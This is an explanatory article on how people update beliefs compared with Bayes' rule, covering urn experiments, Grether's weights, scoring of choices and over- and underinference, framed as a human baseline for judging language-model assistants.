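# Human performance as a baseline for language-model assistants: how people update on evidence and fall short of Bayesian benchmarks

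## Bayes' rule and how to measure distance from it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on a test that researchers also give to an AI model. It helps readers interpret the model's score, since 60% correct is above human performance if people score 40% but far below it if they score 95%. Such baselines have become relevant to assistants built on large language models, which are trained on text and now answer questions, book travel and write code for users. An assistant usually starts with little information about the user and has to revise its estimate of what the user wants as the exchange goes on. Psychologists and economists have studied the same ability in people since the 1960s, usually by comparing the beliefs people report with those that follow from Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that determines how much evidence should change a belief.

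*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the assistant's problem to a flight-booking task. A simulated user picks one of three flights according to a fixed reward function, a set of weights for how much the user likes or dislikes features such as price and duration. The assistant sees the choices but never the weights, and over five rounds it has to work out which flight the user will want. Random picking succeeds a third of the time. The Bayesian benchmark, an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly to the information given, reached 81% after the last round, and people who took the assistant's part reached 47%. The human score can be judged against both chance and the benchmark, which is well below 100% because several reward functions are still possible after five choices.

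### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an assistant has only two hypotheses about a traveller, who cares mainly about price or mainly about time. The prior is the probability it gives to a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Let the prior odds be even, 1 to 1. The traveller now picks a cheap flight with two stops over a dearer direct one. If a price-minded traveller would do that 80% of the time and a time-minded one 20% of the time, the choice is four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. That figure of 4 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies by it:

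posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of "price-minded", a probability of 80%. In the next round the traveller pays a little extra to save an hour, which a time-minded traveller is twice as likely to do as a price-minded one. The likelihood ratio for "price-minded" is therefore one half, so the odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes this cycle for assistants in general.

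The two choices would also have led to 67% in the reverse order, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this path independence. It holds for independent pieces of evidence, and it lets experimenters check for departures from Bayes' rule without knowing anyone's prior. If the same evidence in a different order leaves a person with a different belief, that person has departed from the rule somewhere.

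Bayes' rule works the same way with more hypotheses but requires more calculation. The Bayesian Assistant, the program that serves as the benchmark in the flight exercise, keeps a probability for each of 624 possible reward functions. The probabilities start equal. After every round, the program reweights each one by how compatible its reward function is with the user's choice, then rescales them all to sum to 1. To make a recommendation, an assistant must also use its belief to choose an option. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), which uses the same exercise, defines the Bayes-optimal recommendation as the option with the highest expected utility under the current belief. An assistant, human or otherwise, can therefore fail by holding the wrong belief or by choosing badly from a sound one.

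Comparing people with a Bayesian benchmark is fair only if they had the information that the benchmark uses. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) says that participants need the prior, some account of how the evidence relates to the truth, and the rule by which they will be scored. The experimenter should then judge each decision against the best response to that information, rather than by its outcome. Someone who carries an umbrella on a 70% forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI advice. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in human decisions, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition to support such a conclusion. A gap between people and the Bayesian benchmark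 can therefore result from incomplete instructions, since people who have to guess at the prior are working on a different problem from the benchmark's.

### Edwards's urns and Grether's two weights

The psychologist Ward Edwards, who with his student Lawrence Phillips began the systematic comparison of people with Bayes' rule, used an example that gives all the information needed to calculate the answer. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a long review of this literature, quotes it in full. Two urns each hold millions of poker chips. One urn's chips are 70% red and 30% blue, and the other's are 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. What is the chance that they came from the mostly red urn?

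The prior odds are 1 to 1. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The draw therefore contributes eight factors of 7/3 and four factors of 3/7. Each blue chip cancels a red one, which leaves (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. Odds of 29.6 to 1 are a probability of 29.6/30.6, so the answer is 97%. Most people, Edwards reported, say something like 70% or 80%. (The cancelling has a consequence that few find obvious: eight red and four blue are exactly as strong as four red and no blue.)

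How wrong is 75%? In percentage points it misses by 22, but that figure is of little use for comparing one problem with another, because the room for error shrinks as the correct answer nears 100%. The standard yardstick comes from the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, wanted to test the claim of psychologists that people ignore prior information, and he stated it as a special case of something more general. In the form that Benjamin gives it, the equation puts an exponent on each half of Bayes' rule:

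stated posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ

With c and d both equal to 1 this is Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line relation, which is why researchers can estimate the two weights by ordinary regression from a set of answers:

ln(stated posterior odds) = c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

In Edwards's problem the prior odds are 1, so their logarithm is zero and d drops out. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so c is ln 3 / ln 29.6 = 1.10 / 3.39, or about 0.32. Someone who says 80% has a c of 0.41, and someone who says 70% has a c of 0.25. One red chip would justify odds of 7 to 3, so the person who says 70% has treated a lead of four chips as a lead of one. Edwards (1968) concluded in *Conservatism in human information processing* that people need roughly two to five observations to move as far as one observation should take them.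 The answers of 70% to 80% imply between two and a half and four observations.

The main errors can be defined by the values of c and d. Underinference means c is below 1, so the person revises less than the evidence warrants. Older psychological work calls this conservatism, which *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) describes as a smaller difference between prior and posterior estimates than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Overinference means c is above 1. Base-rate neglect means d is below 1, and at d = 0 the person ignores the prior altogether. A d above 1 has no accepted name because experimenters rarely see it.

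A person can show both underinference and base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to the evidence and to the prior. Each weight compares a person's use of the evidence or the prior with the correct use of it. The two weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so underweighting the evidence doesn't imply overweighting the prior. When the evidence and the prior point the same way, someone with c and d both at one half ends up with a belief too close to 50%, and both low weights contribute to the error. Benjamin interprets the experiments as showing that people usually underweight both.

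When the evidence and the prior conflict, underusing one shifts the answer in the opposite direction from underusing the other, so the two errors can cancel. If the mostly red urn in Edwards's problem had only a 10% chance of being selected, the prior odds would be 1 to 9 and the correct posterior odds would be 29.6/9, or 3.3, a probability of 77%. A person who gives the prior full weight but has a c of 0.32 would answer 25%. Someone who weighs the chips correctly but ignores the prior would answer 97%. A person with c = 0.5 and d = 0.23 badly underuses both, yet would give the correct answer of 77%.

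The older literature was vulnerable to that last problem because it usually measured updating with the "accuracy ratio", the logarithm of a person's posterior odds divided by the logarithm of the correct ones. When priors are unequal, this ratio mixes c and d, and it would give the person in the last example a perfect 1. Benjamin instead isolates c in problems with equal priors, where d has no effect, and d in problems where the evidence favours neither side.

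Papers define these errors differently, which can change who is judged to have made one. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) fits essentially the same equation, with an added constant for a general leaning towards one answer and a term for slips in calculation. But it defines the errors by comparing the two weights with each other, so conservatism means more weight on the prior than on the evidence, and base-rate bias means the reverse. A person with both weights at 0.5 commits two errors by Benjamin's definitions and none by these. Benjamin's version seems better for judging beliefs, since that person's stated probabilities are too close to 50%. The relative version is more useful when the only data are choices between two options, as explained below.

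Both weights describe how people update, not fixed traits of a person. Benjamin uses them only in this way and shows that c changes with features of the problem, such as the number of chips drawn. Recent papers still use the weights. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) applies separate weights to prior odds and likelihood ratios within each of several competing models a participant might hold. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses Grether's equation as a target in training language models to imitate how people update.

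### The update slope for repeated rounds

An assistant, or a person judging one, updates many times, so researchers often use a slope instead of c from a single answer. They get the slope by regressing the change in a person's stated belief at each round on the change that Bayes' rule would have produced. A slope of 1 means the person's updates are Bayesian on average, a slope below 1 means underinference, and a slope above 1 means overinference.

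Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants estimate an AI system's accuracy before and after each of its answers. The Bayesian change in such a task depends on how firmly a person held the starting belief. This firmness is usually expressed as a number of imagined earlier observations. Say a person starts at 50% with a firmness of four. If the AI answers correctly, the surprise is 1 minus 0.5. Dividing that by five, for the four imagined observations plus the real one, gives a Bayesian step of 10 points, which brings the belief to 60%. A second correct answer adds 0.4 divided by six, or 6.7 points, because the steps shrink as evidence accumulates. A participant who moved by 5 points and then by 3.3 would have moved half as far as the Bayesian steps, which is a slope of one half. The estimated slope for participants in this experiment was 0.52.

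To find each person's firmness, Biswas and colleagues asked beforehand what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Each person's updates could then be compared with a benchmark based on their own starting point. Many replies were unusable, and the strictest exclusion rules left 3,430 updates out of 7,200 trials. Looser rules gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49, so the result does not depend on how strictly replies were filtered. Random error in the firmness estimates would probably also flatten the slope somewhat, and may explain some of the apparent caution.

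The slope and Grether's c both measure how far people update relative to Bayes' rule, but their values aren't directly comparable because the slope uses percentage points and c uses the logarithm of the odds. Edwards's respondent moves from 50% to 75% when Bayes' rule gives 97%, covering 25 of the 47 points. That answer gives a slope of 0.53 and a c of 0.32.

### Scoring choices

Often participants pick a flight or name an urn without stating a probability, and the researcher has to score the choice. Researchers use several scoring methods, and a toy example shows how much their scores can differ.

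Suppose people face two problems with two options each. The evidence makes one option 55% probable in the hard problem and 95% probable in the easy one. The Bayesian benchmark is to choose the more probable option both times, which gives an expected accuracy of 75%, the average of 55% and 95%. A person who chooses the less probable option only in the hard problem has an expected accuracy of (45 + 95)/2, or 70%. A person who does so only in the easy problem has an expected accuracy of (55 + 5)/2, or 30%. Tossing a coin gives 50%.

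| | Agreement with Bayes | Expected rate correct | Decision efficiency | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| Errs on the hard problem | 50% | 70% | 93% | 0.8 |
| Errs on the easy problem | 50% | 30% | 40% | −0.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0 |

Counting how often a person's choices match the benchmark's cannot distinguish the three imperfect deciders, as Mu and colleagues point out. They call this count "accuracy", but Qiu and colleagues use the word for how often a recommendation matches the user's actual choice, so readers have to check which measure a paper reports.

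Mu and colleagues prefer decision efficiency, the decision maker's expected rate of correct choices divided by the benchmark's. A mistake lowers the score more when the answer is obvious than when the options are almost equally likely, which seems right. In the toy case, the first person has an efficiency of 93% and the second 40%. But the coin-tosser, who uses no evidence, scores 67%. The score for guessing is above zero and depends on the task.

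The normalised score deals with this by measuring accuracy, the rate of correct choices, relative to chance. It is the person's accuracy minus chance, divided by the benchmark's accuracy minus chance. Guessing scores 0 and the benchmark scores 1. The person who slipped on the hard problem scores 0.8, and the one who slipped on the easy problem scores −0.8.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter baseline than chance, the performance of a rational agent who knows the prior but sees no evidence. In its example, a person decides each night whether to salt a parking lot. The penalty is 10 points for salting needlessly and 100 for failing to salt before a freeze. Freezes come on about 8% of nights. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an expected 7.96 points a night. Perfect use of a forecast that shows its own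 uncertainty reduces the expected loss to 5.69. The difference, 2.27 points, is the most the forecast can save, and the paper uses it as the unit for measuring people's performance.

They also convert the points into pay, at a dollar a night less a cent for each point lost. The agent that never looks at the forecast earns 92.0 cents and the perfect agent earns 94.3. A participant who salts every night loses 9.2 points a night and still earns 90.8 cents, which is 96% of the maximum, but has a normalised score of about −0.55. The percentage of the maximum can be high even for a poor strategy when most of the payoff can be earned without skill.

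In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), an experiment in which people placed bids with the help of charts, participants scored below the prior-only agent with every chart tested. As Wu and colleagues note, such a score doesn't show whether people got anything useful from the display, since they may have done so and then chosen badly. Somebody who always picked the less probable option in the toy case would be right 25% of the time and have a normalised score of −1, yet an onlooker could match the benchmark by reversing every pick. Wu and colleagues use this idea to split the shortfall in two. They calculate what a rational agent could earn from seeing only the person's actions. The gap between that amount and the benchmark is belief loss, a failure to tell different evidence apart. The rest of the shortfall is optimisation loss, a failure to act well on what the person did take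 in.

Choices can also completely hide an error in belief. If asked to name an urn, Edwards's respondent who says 75% would name the mostly red one, and so would a respondent who says 51%. With even priors, any positive c leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule. With uneven priors, the same holds whenever c and d are equal, because shrinking both terms of the logarithmic equation by the same factor never changes which side of even odds the answer falls on. The relative definitions of Mu and colleagues are useful here because, in a two-way choice, only an imbalance between the weights, a leaning or a slip can make choices worse. A person can therefore severely underinfer and still have a decision efficiency of 100%.

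Mu and colleagues reanalysed several older experiments and report that human decision efficiency was above 96%. In one of them, 257 students in California had to judge which of two cages a sample of six balls came from. Two-thirds of the balls in cage A were of one type, compared with half in cage B, and the prior probability of A was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. If those three priors came up equally often, the Bayesian benchmark would name the right cage 69.8% of the time, and an efficiency of 96% would mean being right 67.0% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, an efficiency of 72%, and relying on the prior alone would be right 61.1% of the time, an efficiency of 88%. On the normalised score, 67.0% accuracy comes to 0.86 measured from chance but only 0.68 measured from the prior-only agent. Students with that accuracy would be within 4% of optimal but would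 miss about a third of the improvement that the sample made possible.

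## Urn experiments: people usually infer too little

Edwards's laboratory at the University of Michigan also tested his hypothetical question about the two urns with real poker chips. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a version with five undergraduates. The experimenter chose one bag from a set of ten, each holding 100 chips. Some bags were mostly red and the others mostly blue, in a ratio of 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. The students knew the ratio and how many of the ten bags were of each kind. The experimenter then drew twenty chips, putting each one back, and after every chip the student gave a probability for each kind of bag. Each student went through 24 such sequences and never learned the right answers.

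Because the students knew the prior and the colour ratio, any gap between their answers and the correct ones came from how they used the information. Edwards considered more realistic tasks but thought it almost impossible to work out the correct probabilities outside the laboratory, and nearly as hard to ensure that all participants knew the same amount about the subject.

The students' answers followed the chips consistently but moved far too little. They said 80% to 90% where Bayes' rule gave more than 99.9%. With the 70–30 bags, four of the five answered as a Bayesian would if the bags were between 50–50 and 56–44.

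Phillips and Edwards published three experiments of this kind in 1966, varying the priors, the number of chips, the colour ratio, the payment and the way participants gave their answers. Participants usually inferred too little. The shortfall was no worse with more chips or different priors, but it shrank when each chip carried less information. Edwards wrote in 1968 that changes of opinion are orderly and usually proportional to the changes Bayes' theorem prescribes. Because of this regularity, a single weight, Grether's c, describes the answers well.

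One possible explanation was the answer scale, since someone who has already said 90% has little room left and may hold back. Edwards reports a test with 15 students using 70–30 bags. Five divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five moved a pointer along a scale of odds, which have no upper limit. The washer group had values of c between 0.15 and 0.31. The two odds groups did somewhat better, with overall values of 0.31 and 0.35, so the scale seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall.

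### From chips to stories and back

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky moved the field towards written scenarios. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they argued that people predict whatever outcome best resembles the evidence and pay little attention to prior probabilities. In their best-known experiment, participants read a sketch of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. Half were told that the sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and half that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

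The likelihood ratio of such a sketch is unknown, but it is the same for both groups, so under Bayes' rule their posterior odds should differ by a factor of 5.4 (70/30 divided by 30/70). Over five such sketches, the groups' average answers were 55% and 50%, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. Kahneman and Tversky had already concluded in 1972 that "man is apparently not a conservative Bayesian; he is not Bayesian at all", as quoted by McKenzie in a chapter of the *Handbook of Cognition*.

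This was a sharp reversal from 1967, when a review of more than 160 experiments found that probability theory was a reasonable starting point for describing human inference. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, think that a change in experimental method contributed to the reversal. They examined 604 experiments and found that most of those after 1974 described a situation in words, whereas earlier research had let participants learn from a series of observations.

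Stories also make the correct answer harder to establish. In another problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A cab is involved in an accident, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The textbook answer is a 41% chance that the cab was blue, but the typical participant says 80%. McKenzie relays the psychologist Michael Birnbaum's objection that a sensible witness would know blue cabs are rare and allow for that before calling a cab blue. If the witness does this as well as possible, the correct answer is 82%. A participant who says 80% may have ignored the prior or assumed that the witness had already used it.

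Grether's 1980 experiment went back to physical draws, partly to stop participants from filling in such details themselves. Grether also paid some participants for correct answers. Participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake neglected the prior, as Kahneman and Tversky had predicted, but the evidence was less clear for the rest.

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, describe sessions with the same design at four California colleges. The students, mentioned earlier, saw six balls and named the cage they came from. Their choices show that they did use the prior. When the sample contained four balls of the type more common in cage A, 90% of the answers were "A" if the prior for A was two-thirds, 79% if it was one-half and 38% if it was one-third. A Bayesian would have chosen A in the first two cases and B in the third, though the third was close, with a 59%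 chance that B was right.

### The combined estimates

Benjamin's review pools experiments from 16 papers that used two urns with mirror-image contents and asked for one answer after the whole sample. The table gives the estimated weights on the evidence (c) and the prior (d), both of which would be 1 for a Bayesian.

| | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c, samples of all sizes | 0.20 | 0.38 |
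| c, samples of one chip | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| d | 0.60 | 0.43 |

In Edwards's example, where the correct answer is 97%, a c of 0.20 means saying 66% and a c of 0.38 means saying 78%.

The first two rows differ so much because the figure for all sizes is the slope of a line fitted across problems. Problems with very strong evidence influence that slope most, and people fall furthest short on them. The one-chip figure is a plain average over 16 problems, only seven of them from paid experiments. No single value of c applies across tasks.

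Sample size has a large effect on c. Benjamin found nine papers that varied the size of a single sample while keeping the rest of the problem the same, and in all nine c was lower for larger samples. This is probably because people attend to the proportion of red chips, although only the lead of red over blue matters. Two red chips out of two look like much stronger evidence than 51 out of 100, although red leads by two in both samples. Phillips and Edwards had found that sample size made no difference, but in their experiments the chips arrived one by one.

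Tversky and Dale Griffin tested this in 1992 with samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. The more common outcome leads by three in each sample, so with their 60–40 mixture the correct answer is always 77%. Participants gave less extreme answers as the samples got larger. Kahneman and Tversky had found a stronger effect in 1972, using decks in which two-thirds of the cards carried one mark. The correct probability was 80% for a sample split 4 to 2, 94% for 8 to 4 and more than 99.99% for 40 to 20. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. Most experiments, however, find that people give sample size some weight. In Benjamin's pooled data, the weight on the proportion is 0.85 and the weight on sample size is 0.41, when both should be 1.

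People also make a smaller fraction of the correct update when the urns differ more. In log-odds terms, a chip from an 80–20 urn is 3.4 times as informative as one from a 60–40 urn, but Benjamin's estimates imply that participants treat it as only about 1.6 times as informative.

To estimate d, Benjamin predicted what participants would have answered with even priors, then measured how far uneven priors moved their answers from those predictions. When d is 0.60, people treat a prior of 80% as if it were 70%. When d is 0.43, the estimate for paid experiments, they treat it as if it were about 64%.

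Payment therefore has a mixed effect. People in paid experiments use the evidence better but the prior worse, so money doesn't seem simply to make people more careful. However, these comparisons are between different experiments, and the paid ones may differ in other ways. Phillips, as summarised by Edwards, directly compared an unpaid group with three groups paid under different formulas. Two of the formulas made answers more accurate than no payment and the third made them less accurate, but every group still inferred too little.

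### What the averages hide

The pooled estimates come from the mean or median answer to each problem, so they may not describe any individual. Suppose half of a group solves Edwards's problem correctly and says 97%, while the other half ignores the chips and says 50%. The mean answer is 73.5%, which gives a c of 0.30. A reader would conclude that people extract about a third of the information, although nobody in the group did.

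Real groups are less neatly divided, but individuals still vary widely. Among the 15 students who worked with washers, spoken odds or a pointer, individual values of c ran from 0.15 to 0.76, and the pointer group alone covered almost all of that range. Some participants didn't weigh the evidence as intended. When the same students worked with 60–40 bags, seven of the ten who answered in odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen, and Edwards left those data out of the analysis. In a 1972 experiment that Benjamin cites, about two-fifths of participants seemed to use the sample proportion as their probability. El-Gamal and Grether sorted their students by the rule that best fitted their choices and found that Bayes' rule was the most common, followed by ignoring the prior and then by overweighting it.

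So the distribution of scores in a human baseline matters as well as the average. For example, an AI model with a c of 0.30 would match the mean of the imaginary group above but would not resemble anyone in it.

### Do participants distrust the experimenter?

All of these comparisons assume that participants believed what they were told. Edwards said in 1965 that the students behaved as though they did not believe the stated contents of the bags, but he meant this as a description of their answers. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, take the idea literally. If participants doubt that the draws are honest, they should revise less under Bayes' rule, so what looks like an error may be good reasoning.

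Their model distinguishes the chip that a random draw would have produced from the chip the experimenter shows. Suppose a participant thinks the two have the same colour only 60% of the time. With 70–30 bags, the participant should then expect to be shown a red chip 54% of the time from the mostly red bag (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 46% of the time from the mostly blue bag. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.17, so a perfect Bayesian with this doubt would have a c of 0.19.

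Corner and colleagues correctly point out that the model also reproduces the finding that underinference is worse with 70–30 bags than with 60–40 bags. But the two values of c are 0.189 and 0.197, and no experiment of this size could detect that difference.

Participants had some reason to doubt that the draws were random. In the classic experiments they often weren't, because the experimenter could recognise the desired chip by touch. For the 15 students in the test of answer scales, the experimenter had prepared the sequences in advance, kept only those that looked typical, and pretended to draw them. *The importance of being conservative* proves more generally that anyone who treats doubtful data as fully reliable will reach odds that are too extreme.

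Distrust would explain the one-chip average c of 0.70 with 70–30 bags if participants suspected that about 14% of the chips had the wrong colour, and the 0.86 in paid experiments if they suspected about 6%. Doubts of that size seem quite possible. A c near 0.20 would require them to suspect about 40%, which is hard to believe of people who have no particular reason to think the experimenter is cheating.

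The model has a larger difficulty with sample size. It treats every chip as equally doubtful, so c stays the same however many chips there are. Corner and colleagues count this in the model's favour because it agrees with Phillips and Edwards, but it conflicts with the nine papers on single samples. The model predicts identical answers to Griffin and Tversky's four problems, because the lead was always three. For the 1972 decks, it predicts that a participant who suspected 40% of the cards would say 57% after a 4-to-2 split and 94% after a 40-to-20 split, but the median answers were 68% and 70%.

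Doubt about the sample as a whole might do better than doubt about each draw, because it would cap the answer however long the sample was. The paper doesn't model this, though it concedes that doubting each draw separately is arguably wrong when a single experimenter produces them all.

Distrust also doesn't explain other errors. Doubt about the chips gives participants no reason to discount the prior, so they would also have to distrust how the experimenter picked the bag. Distrust can only make revisions smaller, but people revise too much in some urn problems, particularly when the two urns have similar contents.

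To guard against distrust, El-Gamal and Grether had the students in each session elect a monitor, who inspected the cages, watched the draws and checked that the experimenters were telling the truth. Ignoring the prior was still the second most common rule. We can learn little about underinference from this result, because the students only named a cage, and someone who infers too little can still name the same cage as someone who infers correctly.

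A better test would combine honest draws with stated probabilities. Corner and colleagues suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves, and note that participants in an earlier experiment who did so appeared to neglect base rates less. Until someone compares the two procedures directly, it seems fair to attribute part of the one-chip shortfall to distrust. The failure to give large samples enough weight needs another explanation.

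### From known odds to open-ended advice

Even participants who trust the experimenter may bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, argue that underinference could be a product of the laboratory. Everyday evidence is often redundant, since a second report may only repeat the first. It may also be unreliable, or out of date because the situation has changed. Someone used to such evidence will revise their beliefs cautiously, and will look too cautious when given independent draws from a bag that never changes.

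There is some support for this. In one study that Winkler and Murphy discuss, participants judged from people's heights whether a sample consisted of men or women. Heights are mathematically more complicated than coloured chips but much more familiar, and underinference was about half as large. Another study tested whether people treat the bag as if its contents might change, and found evidence against it. Most of these tests were artificial, so they can't establish how people reason in their ordinary work.

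An assistant's evidence about a user is more like everyday evidence than like draws from an urn. A traveller who complains twice about the same delayed flight has not provided two independent observations, and a traveller who chose the cheapest ticket last month may have a larger budget now. The assistant also isn't told how probable a complaint would be under each possible set of preferences. Winkler and Murphy observe that in realistic situations there may be no statistical model that everyone would accept, and without one there is no agreed benchmark. A c of 0.38 in the urn experiments therefore doesn't show that human advisers extract 38% of the information in what their clients tell them.

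Edwards divided the processing of information into judging what a single item implies and combining many items into an overall belief. Urn experiments isolate the combining, because the experimenter supplies the likelihoods. Edwards proposed that military command systems should leave the judging to people and give the combining to a computer. The urn results support giving the combining to a computer, because people combine evidence poorly even when they know the likelihoods. An adviser has to estimate the likelihoods first, which urn experiments don't test.

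## When people infer too much, and what explains both errors

The urn experiments that established underinference rarely used weak evidence. Benjamin's review covers 21 papers in which people judged between two urns with mirror-image contents, and whenever participants saw a single chip, its colour made up at least 60% of one urn. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* and found that people revised their beliefs too much.

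They explain both errors by people's uncertainty about how strong a piece of evidence is. A voter who reads a good poll for a candidate knows that the candidate's chances have risen, but has only a rough idea of how much. A voter with no idea at all would raise their estimate by the same moderate amount after every good poll, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. Because a rough idea may be wrong, the voter should adjust it towards the usual strength of such news, which produces milder forms of both errors.

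The model measures the strength of evidence, S, as the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, people perceive

perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 for someone who judges strength perfectly. It falls towards 0 as the person's estimates get noisier. The constant k depends mainly on how strong the person expects evidence to be. Dividing perceived strength by S gives Grether's c, the weight on the evidence. This weight is above 1 for weak evidence and falls as the evidence gets stronger. Augenblick and colleagues also prove that there is a single switching point between the two errors under much looser assumptions, which don't require this formula.

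They depend on people noticing the evidence and knowing which way it points. People who ignore very weak evidence won't overinfer from it, and people who are unsure which way evidence points will revise their beliefs less, which usually means underinference.

### Cards, basketball and markets

In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made it hard to give a round answer. Over twelve rounds, the correct answers ranged from barely above 50% to about 95%. Almost everyone revised in the right direction. The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76.

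Suppose the green deck has 177 spades and 160 diamonds, the purple deck has the reverse, and the card drawn is a spade. The likelihood ratio is 177/160, or 1.11, so the correct probability of green is 52.5% and S is 0.10. Perceived strength is 0.88 × 0.10^0.76, or 0.15, which corresponds to an answer of 53.8%. The weight on the evidence, c, is about 1.5.

If the green deck instead has 321 spades and 16 diamonds, the likelihood ratio is 20, the correct answer is 95.3% and S is 3.0. Perceived strength is only 2.03, which corresponds to an answer of 88.4% and a c of 0.68. Participants switched from inferring too much to inferring too little when the correct answer rose above about 64%. The overinference is small in percentage points, at 1.3 for the weak card in this example compared with a shortfall of 6.9 for the strong card. For the very weakest cards, though, participants responded as if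 the evidence were more than twice as strong as it was.

These estimates fit the older results for single chips. For one chip from a 70–30 urn, the curve gives a c of 0.92, fairly close to the average of 0.86 in paid one-chip experiments. For Edwards's twelve chips it gives 0.66, but the answers Edwards reported imply 0.25 to 0.41. The number of chips probably explains part of this gap. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people respond less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, and that this reduction is about the same for weak and strong evidence.

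A follow-up with 500 new participants varied the prior by using two, three or four decks. The switching point was similar, at 68%. Participants used the prior almost correctly, with a weight (d) between 0.94 and 0.98, much higher than Benjamin's pooled estimate of 0.60. The prior was easy to grasp here because the decks were equally likely and participants could count them. They neglected the prior only when the evidence was strong.

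Problems about card decks resemble a mathematics test, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The benchmark was an online calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter matters much less than one near the end of the game, and the fans knew this but underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

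The estimates for the fans were k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, which put the switch at the strength of a card that makes one deck 55% likely, well below the 64% in the first experiment. So 64% is not a general threshold. If people shade their judgments towards the strength they expect, the threshold should move with the evidence they are used to, although Augenblick and colleagues leave open how people form that expectation.

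Nobody knows the correct probability at every moment in a real market, so the tests on betting and financial data relied on a property of Bayesian beliefs. Movement is the squared change in a belief, and uncertainty is the belief multiplied by one minus the belief. On average, a Bayesian's movement equals the fall in uncertainty. For example, a team that is one point ahead with two points left to play, each equally likely to go to either side, has a 75% chance of winning. After the next point, its chance will be 100% or 50%. Movement is 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and goes to 0 or 0.25, an average fall of 0.0625. A belief that rises three percentage points and then falls back has total movement of 0.0018 but no fall in uncertainty. When beliefs often do this, people are reacting to news that carries little information.

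The data were more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and the prices of options on the S&P 500, a US share index, from 1996 to 2018. Option prices imply probabilities because an option's payoff depends on where the index stands on a fixed date. News is usually weak long before the outcome and strong just before it. In all five sports and in the options market, prices moved too much early and too little near the end. In basketball, the shift from too much to too little came around the end of the third quarter, much as it did for the fans in the experiment. For options, it came about ten trading days before the final date.

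Regressing movement on the fall in uncertainty should give a slope of 1 if prices are Bayesian. The slopes were 0.81 to 0.95 for the sports and 0.73 for options, after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. But prices aren't any one person's beliefs, and base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement, so the market data alone can't establish the cause. They are best read as a sign that the laboratory result also holds when the stakes are large.

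### More hypotheses, or a different question

An assistant usually has to consider more than two hypotheses about a user. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) varied the number of bags from two to eleven in the classic experiment with bags of coloured balls. Participants generally revised their beliefs too little with two equally likely bags, but most revised them too much with three, whatever the mix of colours. This overreaction grew steadily as the number of bags rose to eleven.

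Their example is an asset whose price may rise or fall. If the asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of a rise, or bad, with a 30% chance, one rise should lift the probability of "good" from 50% to 70%. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely, one rise should lift the probability of "good" only from 20% to 28%, because the intermediate types could easily have produced the rise too.

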